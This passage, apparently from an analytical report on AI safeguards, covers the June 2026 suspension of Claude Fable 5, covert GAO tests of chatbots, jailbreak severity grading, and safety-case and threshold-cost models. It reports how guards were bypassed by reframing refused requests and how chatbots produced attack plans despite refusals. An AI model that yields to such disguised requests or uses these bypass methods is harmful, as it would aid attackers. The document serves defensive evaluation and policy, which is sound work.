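SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The new version refused every request with the guards off, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The quick repair suggests that restoring refusals on one known task is not hard, but it doesn't show how reliably the model would refuse disguised requests. SecureBio also points out that guards are sometimes switched off for trusted customers, who then use the base model alone.

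Results like these can go out of date quickly, because developers change a system after release without changing its name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on models from ten developers. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

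### Covert tests of chatbots

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as an ordinary malicious user might. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced feasible attack plans, each in under 12 hours. Two plans were for a mass-casualty bombing and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

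GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one of the two scenarios and reported the results under letters instead of names, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Readers therefore can't use the results to rank the companies, or determine a success rate from one scenario per chatbot.

This is compatible with FAR.AI's finding that Claude and GPT models resisted every universal jailbreak, because GAO's staff could respond to each refusal and needed only one plan. They also ran their tests before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out. The subject probably mattered too. A plan for an attack on the grid consists largely of targets, times and methods, and GAO says the information was not new. The chatbots helped by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. A guard trained to recognise dangerous chemistry or biology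 has little to detect in such material, because most of the individual questions could come from a journalist or an engineer.

In all four tests, GAO's prompts led the chatbot to refuse, remove information or suspend the account, but the staff got around these responses with common techniques. So the systems detected signs of misuse each time but failed to stop the same people from continuing.

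## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with guards that sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way past the cybersecurity guard. Anthropic then withdrew both models for everyone. The dispute that followed was largely about how much harm can result when a request gets past a guard.

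### From release to withdrawal

At launch, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. According to SC Media, the Institute got past the safeguards in a few hours on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it could get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, though it never completed a long attack. The Institute warned that these were interim results from a short test, and that the time taken doesn't measure how robust the safeguards are.

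On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials about its own researchers' bypass. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to do so, with no details of the threat.

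The export controls arrived that evening and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. Willison, who had a script checking the service every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

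### How dangerous the bypass was

The researchers' technique was to reframe a direct request that Fable 5 had refused. The model then complied and identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how a flaw could be exploited.

The government was mainly concerned about what the underlying model could do. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats in the same way because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. If that is right, only the guards kept an unusually dangerous ability from the public, and an easy bypass was alarming even if it had not yet led to anything terrible. Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct, and one told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved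 the release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune (2026). When the company later tested other models on the same material, less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All of the models it tried, at least eight, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

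Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model that can repair faulty code and write tests to confirm the repair works, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She agreed that the bypass was easy, as Kahn (2026) reports, but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter calling for the controls to be lifted, though by her account her colleagues had not read the report.

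Moussouris describes scripts that test fixes, while Anthropic describes code that demonstrates an exploit. Both descriptions may be accurate, since one way to test a fix is to try to trigger the original flaw.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have produced on harder material. According to Moussouris, the researchers used software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Anthropic's post describes no test of the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find, which mattered most to the government's case.

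The government published no such test either. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the guards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive for the suspension, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

### The safety margin

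Anthropic's main defence against small bypasses is to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model.

Suppose a guard scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones would normally score 70 or more. Someone finds a framing that lowers any score by 15 points. If the guard blocks everything above 60, a dangerous request that would have scored 70 now scores 55 and gets through. If the guard blocks everything above 40, it still blocks that request. The framing then helps only with requests that would have scored between 40 and 55, most of which are harmless. But the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 60.

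Anthropic says that Amazon's technique worked only inside this margin. An outsider would naturally call it a failure when the guard passes a request that it normally blocks, but the failure does little harm if Anthropic would have preferred to allow the request.

A margin does not help against a framing that lowers scores by more than the margin's width. In the example, a framing that lowered the score by 40 points would get the dangerous request through at either setting. Such large shifts occur in some guards. In Karne's experiment, indirect wording got most harmful requests past Llama Guard 3.

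The margin also depends on a clear idea of what is dangerous. In a July post on its safeguards, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, which the guard should always block.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as developing exploits, which professionals also need but which the guard blocks for the general public.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The guard should allow many of these but blocks a large share as part of the margin.
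- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, which the guard blocks only by mistake.

The line between the two middle groups was hard to apply to Fable 5. Finding a flaw counted as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find it, and low-risk if they could. A guard that screens a request before the work starts would have to estimate how hard an undiscovered flaw is to find.

### Falling back to a weaker model

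Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that the guard flags, has less dangerous abilities than Fable 5 and can refuse a request itself.

An attacker can therefore get Opus 4.8's answer whether or not the guard catches the request. The damage from a guard miss is only the difference between the two models:

extra harm from a miss = harm from Fable 5's answer − harm from Opus 4.8's answer

In Anthropic's tests, this difference was close to zero for the flaws in Amazon's report, but it could be very large for an unknown flaw that Opus 4.8 would never have found in widely used software. A miss rate that counts both cases equally is a poor measure of the risk.

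mtslive argues in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that careful wording might get one forbidden question answered, but that avoiding detection throughout a long attack is much harder. If a guard had an independent 10% chance of catching each step of a 30-step attack, all 30 steps would get through about 4% of the time. An attacker who could retry after each block would do better. The UK AI Security Institute's results fit this argument. Its testers quickly got past the guards on single questions but didn't finish a long attack.

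In Anthropic's launch tests, which involved no attempts at evasion, Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks when the guard simply blocked requests. With the fallback switched on, the system can do whatever the weaker Opus 4.8 can do, so its safety depends partly on that model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the later Fable 5.1, notes that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests happened on the fallback model.

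The fallback also makes false positives less disruptive, which is why Anthropic can accept such a wide margin. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier gets a weaker answer instead of none. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argues that users should compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which they would otherwise use all the time, and not with an unguarded Mythos 5, which they were never going to get.

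That argument works better for people who rarely trigger the guard than for security professionals. At launch, Anthropic reported that the guards fired in under 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief treated this as a false positive rate of about 5% and found far more blocked requests in practice. The two observations are compatible because Anthropic's figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security. The figure also includes correct blocks, so it is not a false positive rate.

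### The price in blocked requests

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier that ended the suspension would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted in June that any repair would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She had also written that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed. Anthropic did block the technique, but the added false positives make the model less useful to defenders, much as she had predicted.

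Some users thought the model itself had become worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company soon found that the weights were unchanged and that the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic then loosened the guards in two steps.

| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect on users | Published evidence about misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 released | Guards fire in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak found, but progress towards one |
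| 30 June | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure given | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | Biology guard retrained | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No miss rate |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 released with updated cybersecurity guard | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session | Several tests, described below |

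Anthropic's announcements use the 85% figure in two ways. In August, Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two claims would match only if nearly all the fallbacks had come from such requests. Researchers benefited less than patients and students, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

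Anthropic describes the 60% figure both as a cut in false positives and as a cut in all interventions, and says it comes partly from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which the guard for Fable 5 often blocked. If half of the old interventions had involved such work, allowing it would have cut interventions by 50% without making the guard any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the reduction came from the policy change.

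Fable 5.1's guard did improve at allowing work that had always been permitted. In a sample of real traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive, it blocked much less than Fable 5's guard, though still more than Opus 5's, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

False positives also continued to affect performance on ordinary tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two models have identical weights, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity guards firing on unrelated tasks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

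Anthropic has also tried to help defenders without giving them direct access to Mythos 5, the unguarded model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into security products that return only a specific result, such as a repair for a flaw. This leaves an attacker much less room to steer the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, kept the cybersecurity and biology guards, and that the company expanded the programmes through which vetted organisations can use Mythos.

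### Whether misses rose

For biology, the question remains open, because Anthropic gave no miss rate for the retrained guard and FAR.AI had tested the earlier one.

There is much more evidence for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's guard caught essentially everything in Anthropic's fixed set of harmful examples, but a perfect score can't show whether the guard has become worse on harder inputs. Anthropic therefore also ran an adaptive test, in which an automated attacker had 400 calls to the guarded model, saw when the guard blocked it, and could return to an earlier point and try again. Each task had a goal that a program could check, such as encrypting a victim's files. After eight runs per model, Anthropic judged Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5.

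Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, one of which turned out to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers used requests that Anthropic's rules allow individually. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, but doesn't report testing this.

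A second company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attack or defence. It got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others, though 100 questions are too few to rule out occasional misses.

Together, these tests make a large rise in cybersecurity misses unlikely, but Anthropic ran or commissioned most of them, and the definition of a miss had changed in the meantime. Gray Swan's attacker also got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them. Neither counted as a break because the new policy permits both. Much of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get in June was therefore permitted less than three months later.

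The model's own refusals also became slightly less reliable. With no guards or standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.3% of harmful requests in Anthropic's general safety test, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. With the standing instructions used in the Claude app, both figures were about 0.5%. The test covers 16 subjects, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a cyberattack request that got past the guard. But developers who use the model without such instructions have somewhat less protection behind the guard than before.

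### Grading a jailbreak

The suspension exposed a practical problem, which is that companies and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a bypass is. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique works on.
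- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

A draft from early July turns these four criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4, on which each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up the scores on the criteria to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams already use to rate software flaws.

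Under the capability criterion, a jailbreak's severity depends on when it happens. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when the example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

By this standard, Amazon's bypass would probably belong at the bottom of the scale, because weaker models could produce the same results. The officials who ordered the suspension seem to have given more weight to how easy the technique was and to what else the model might do. Under the draft rules, ease of use can't raise the provisional score of a jailbreak with no capability gain. The score therefore depends heavily on whether assessors find a capability gain, which depends on the outputs they examine. If they look only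 at the examples in a report, they may underrate a technique that would also work on harder targets. The discretion to raise a score could correct for this, but only if someone tests the technique on those targets.

Anthropic's September system card still used the same four criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal overlaps with these criteria, so at least the outline has support beyond Anthropic. Anthropic also opened a channel where anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel for letting researchers publish their findings and warn other companies, but notes that the channel pays nothing and doesn't cover jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

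## How defenders decide what to rely on

Severity scores grade a jailbreak after someone has found it, but a developer has to decide how much to trust each layer before then. People who work on safeguards disagree about guards that small changes to the input can defeat. Some would ignore such a guard, and some value it because it makes attacks harder. Others would put the effort into the base model's refusals, or combine several layers with monitoring.

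### Giving a weak guard no credit

The main argument for ignoring a weak guard is that it gives false assurance. An operator who trusts it may release a more capable model or neglect the model's refusals. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed how this can happen. In one test, the guards blocked every request while the model's own refusals had almost disappeared.

The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, made a similar argument about safeguards in general after UK tests of an older Anthropic model. It wrote that in any other industry, a key product that failed key safety tests would face a recall. The comparison is loose because a jailbreak does harm only when someone deliberately seeks one out, unlike faulty brakes, which endanger ordinary drivers.

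A developer shouldn't rely on a guard against a class of perturbation until someone has tested it on that class. This standard is more convincing than the stricter one some people hold, which accepts a guard only if skilled testers who adapt to it fail to get past it. Almost no guard meets the stricter standard, since Davies and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model they tried. Under the stricter standard, a guard that stops 95% of harmful requests also fails, just like one that stops none.

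### Counting the extra effort

Many people who attempt something harmful are not experts, and a guard that blocks their first few tries may stop them. For everyone else, it adds work. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Safeguards therefore add real effort only in subjects where the developer has invested in protection.

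A published jailbreak can undo the protection that a strong guard provides. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker can also switch to another model. If a poorly protected model is good enough for the attacker's purpose, a strong guard on a rival model adds only the effort of switching.

Evidence for this position would come from measuring how many hours, how many queries or how much money people like the expected attackers need to succeed reliably. Tests by experts are less informative here. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, but that figure doesn't show how many unskilled users give up.

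### Putting the effort into refusals

A model's own refusals have some advantages over a guard. They still work when an operator switches the guards off for trusted customers, and they don't depend on a smaller model interpreting the request correctly. Some researchers also hoped that more capable models would recognise harmful requests well enough to resist jailbreaks without special work.

There is little evidence so far that models become much more robust as they become more capable. In a contest that the UK Institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust, according to Davies. He credits targeted investment instead, which can include extra training of the model itself, so working on refusals may still help even if waiting for smarter models does little.

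A better objection to relying on refusals is that anyone with a model's weights can train them away. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model would be a deeper fix, but Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out that a little more training can often undo that too. Some models can't refuse at all. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that models built for biological data can't recognize a user's intent, so most of the safety has to come from external controls, especially limits on who gets access.

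To show that refusals work, a developer would need to test the base model on altered requests with every guard switched off.

### Combining layers and watching accounts

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends layered defences and monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. The Institute's automated attack had shown that judging one interaction at a time may not be enough, even with better classifiers. The Institute ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably get a normal account banned.

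Anthropic describes a similar combination of classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring for Claude Fable 5. It also uses human review to enforce its rules.

Monitoring can make even a weak guard useful. Suppose a guard catches only 20% of disguised harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and the operator reviews any account with at least three flags in 25 requests. If the flags are independent, the operator will review about 90% of people who send 25 disguised harmful requests and about 1 in 3,800 ordinary users. But a toxicologist whose questions trigger the guard 10% of the time has a 46% chance of being reviewed, so a person should look at the account before the operator bans it.

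Banning users only works if the operator sees the traffic, those users can't easily open new accounts, and the harm takes many requests. It can't prevent harm from a single dangerous answer or from a model running on the attacker's own computer.

Adding layers isn't always worthwhile. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, adding six safeguards to a guard brought no detectable gain against one kind of attack and left most harmless requests unanswered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about the ideal combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resilience to new attacks.

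Layered defenses with monitoring are still the best-supported choice for a hosted model, since they don't require any one layer to be reliable. Evidence for a particular set of layers would come from testing the whole system, including how soon the monitoring detects the testers.

### What published standards ask for

The most detailed proposal for biology comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, makes seven recommendations to developers:

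1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts.
2. Report robustness in a standard form, including how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.
3. Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major way of offering the model, since they can differ between platforms and access tiers.
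4. Specify how the requirements get stricter as the model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and updates.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other oversight wherever those researchers get a model with looser restrictions.

*BioTIER* (2026) introduces the set of biology prompts that SecureBio reruns on many models, which could serve as a shared benchmark. The third recommendation would also help with the problem SecureBio found, because a developer would have to report separately on any version it offers without guards.

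GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results for all safeguards into "safeguard levels" that indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attackers. A single level would be easier to act on than many separate scores, but it could hide a weak safeguard if another is strong.

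FAR.AI's Minimal Standard (Timm and colleagues) requires that no known or easily discoverable version of a set of common jailbreaks reliably produces help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A system that fails lacks defences that other developers already use, but one that passes may still be insecure, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target.

Their five security recommendations are to:

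- monitor the model's reasoning, which may reveal an unsafe answer that the final text disguises;
- monitor its internal activations;
- filter inputs and outputs independently;
- train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's;
- test combinations of jailbreaks as well as single techniques.

Some defenders want filters to handle common encodings, structured data, text in images and the earlier conversation, but they advise against relying on text filters alone because obfuscation and indirect phrasing can often get past them. They expect activation monitors to be harder to bypass in many cases. That may be true, but typing errors and indirect wording have both caused probes, a type of activation monitor, to miss harmful requests, so developers should test these monitors the same way they test text filters.

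The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process but no pass mark. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and plan are sufficient. The evidence can include static tests, automated attacks and red-teaming of single components or the whole system. The Institute also wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence.

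GovAI, FAR.AI and the Institute would accept different evidence that a layer works. GovAI wants comparable results for each deployment, including false positives. FAR.AI's static test can show that the defences are inadequate, but not that they are adequate. The Institute accepts many kinds of evidence if the developer explains how they support a stated requirement.

### How a safety case credits a guard

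A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) sketch one for a hosted assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so the argument doesn't cover well-funded groups.

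The developer has to keep the extra risk from the assistant below a chosen limit:

extra risk = *R*(assistant with safeguards) − *R*(no assistant)

Each *R* is the expected damage per year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend.

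In this model, safeguards work by causing delay. Suppose an attacker could make *Q* useful requests per day to an unprotected assistant, so *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days. If getting around the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, then:

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some people give up first.

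To estimate *E*(*r*), paid testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the main test. The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time a second team needed to get a new one.

The main test covers refusals and classifiers together, so it doesn't show how much the guard contributes. A developer can find out by running the test with and without the guard:

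guard's credit = *R*(refusals only) − *R*(refusals and guard)

Suppose that each year, 100 people try to cause some harm that would take 20 days with an unprotected assistant, and anyone who finishes has a 5% chance of success. Refusals add 5 days, and 60 people are willing to spend the resulting 25 days, so the expected number of successes is 3. The guard adds another 35 days, which only 10 people are willing to spend, so expected successes fall to 0.5. The guard therefore prevents an expected 2.5 successes a year.

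Then testers find that reworded requests often get past the guard, so it really adds only 5 days. If 50 people would spend 30 days, the expected number of successes is 2.5, and the guard prevents only 0.5 successes.

This calculation leaves out the guard's block rate, because blocking a request the model would have refused anyway prevents no additional harm. The result also depends on whether the developer credits the guard or the model's refusals first. Crediting refusals first makes sense when the developer is deciding whether to add a guard to a model that already refuses.

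The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests testing components separately when a full test is impractical, then combining the results. This approach is reasonable for bans, which mainly slow attackers down. It is riskier for a safety classifier and a model's refusals, because the same wording can get past both.

A safety case also has to remain valid after release. Clymer and colleagues propose continuous testing and a promise to respond within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices needed time to use the answers. A one-month response would be too slow for harm that takes only a few days. They warn that the simulation uses a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so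 its output can't settle a close decision.

Published evidence has not always met this standard. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on four developers' biology safeguards, says OpenAI and Anthropic presented decent evidence that their safeguards are robust, but not a full, valid safety case.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Kumar and colleagues list what an operator has to trade off: harmful answers that get through, lost usefulness, false positives and delay. Putting a price on each gives a simple rule for choosing the threshold *τ*. Leaving out delay and running costs, the cost per million requests is:

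cost(*τ*) = *H* × (harmful answers that reach users) + *B* × (harmless requests that only the guard stops)

*H* measures how bad one harmful answer is, and *B* measures how bad one false positive is. The count of false positives excludes requests that the base model would have refused anyway.

The table applies this to four deployments. **Every number is invented**, and all four deployments use the same guard to simplify comparison. Of the harmful requests that the base model would answer, the guard misses 70% at a loose threshold, 40% at a medium one and 20% at a strict one. It wrongly blocks 0.05%, 0.5% and 3% of harmless requests at the same three thresholds. The cheapest option is in bold.

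| Deployment | Harmful requests the model would answer, per million | *H* | *B* | No guard | Loose | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | 10 | $10,000 | $0.50 | $100,000 | $70,250 | $42,500 | **$35,000** |
| Open-weight model | 200 | $100 | $1 | $20,000 | $14,500 | **$13,000** | $34,000 |
| Same model, weakened refusals | 2,000 | $100 | $1 | $200,000 | $140,500 | $85,000 | **$70,000** |
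| Low-risk chatbot | 100 | $20 | $1 | $2,000 | **$1,900** | $5,800 | $30,400 |

Operators should measure the miss rates for such a calculation on altered requests, in roughly the mix they expect to receive. Measuring them on plain requests will make the guard look more useful than it is.

### A hosted frontier model with purpose-built classifiers

Defenders should rely mainly on classifiers for the few subjects the classifiers cover, with the model's own refusals as a backup and account monitoring to supplement both. For other subjects, defenders rely mainly on the model's refusals.

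The developer should run adaptive tests on the whole system for each dangerous subject, and then test the base model with the safety classifiers off. It should repeat both tests for every access tier and record how long its monitoring takes to detect the testers.

The threshold should be strict. In the invented example, moving from medium to strict prevents two harmful answers and blocks 25,000 more harmless requests, at a cost of $12,500. That is worthwhile if a harmful answer costs more than $6,250, so the operator only needs to know whether the cost is above that amount. Anthropic made a similar choice with Fable 5's large safety margin, and the fallback to a weaker model makes each false positive less disruptive.

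For a possible mass-casualty weapon, *H* is so large and uncertain that the rule could justify blocking almost everything. Defenders do better to set a limit on risk through a safety case, then choose the threshold that blocks the fewest harmless requests while staying within that limit.

### An open-weight model behind an off-the-shelf guard

A guard around an open-weight model protects only the operator's service. If attackers can get the same dangerous information by running the model on their own computers, the guard prevents little extra harm. It can still protect the service's users, and it stops people who wouldn't know how to run a model themselves.

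Within the service, defenders often have to rely mostly on the guard, because many open models have weak refusals. Off-the-shelf guards may not be strong enough for this. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, put a small public classifier behind Mistral 7B. Measured attack success on 50 known jailbreak prompts fell only from 98% to 90%. On 50 requests for malicious code, it fell from 48% to 44% with a cut-off of 0.5 and to 38% with a cut-off of 0.8. The lower rate at 0.8 is odd, because a higher cut-off should block fewer answers, but the difference is only three prompts.

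A bigger problem is that the same classifier both filtered the answers and judged the results. Since the system replaced every flagged answer with a refusal, few of the resulting answers should have counted as harmful. The 90% figure suggests that the classifier often reacted to the harmful prompt even when the reply was a refusal. The experiment therefore can't show how many harmful answers reached the user.

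Abdulkadir also searched automatically for good settings, using a score that gave 40% of the weight to each kind of attack and 10% each to delay and to flagged answers on harmless prompts. An operator could do the same with weights that reflect its own priorities, but should use a separate judge and count how many harmless requests the guard blocks. It should also test several guards and the base model on the same altered requests, since the best guard is the one that catches the harmful requests its model would answer. In the invented example, the medium threshold performs best overall, but only slightly better than the loose one.

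### A fine-tuned model with weakened refusals

Fine-tuning a model for a particular job can weaken its refusals, even if nobody intended it. The system then relies mainly on the safety classifier by default, although no one may have tested the classifier in that role. Earlier measurements of the combined system no longer apply, because the model now answers requests it used to refuse.

With the guard off, the developer should compare the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, on both plain and altered requests. It should then repeat the whole-system test, paying special attention to requests the model used to refuse but now answers.

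In the table, fine-tuning raises the number of harmful requests that the model would answer from 200 to 2,000 per million, and the cheapest threshold changes from medium to strict. Even with the strict threshold, the cost is $70,000, compared with $13,000 before fine-tuning. Adjusting the guard recovers only a small part of the loss, so the developer should use the strict threshold while it repairs the model's refusals, and then choose the threshold again. If it can't repair them, it can restrict access to the model, much as developers do for biological models that cannot refuse.

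### A low-risk consumer chatbot

For a chatbot that helps people choose recipes or track parcels, defenders can rely mostly on the base model's refusals and should set the guard's threshold loosely. In the invented example, the guard saves only $100 per million requests at that setting, so it isn't worth running if it costs more than that. A guard limited to a few serious subjects, such as self-harm, might be better.

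The most useful measurement here is the false positive rate on real messages, including misspelled ones and long pasted texts. Most alterations in these messages will be accidental, so static tests are more informative than they would be for a frontier model. The operator should still try some harmful requests on the finished product, because the operator's instructions to the model may have changed how it refuses.

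A harmless purpose doesn't make a chatbot low-risk. A recipe assistant built on a frontier model may still be able to answer questions about weapons, and someone blocked elsewhere might try it for that reason. The operator should check what the base model can do and whether its provider's safeguards still apply. If the model is dangerous without them, it needs the same protection as any other hosted frontier model.
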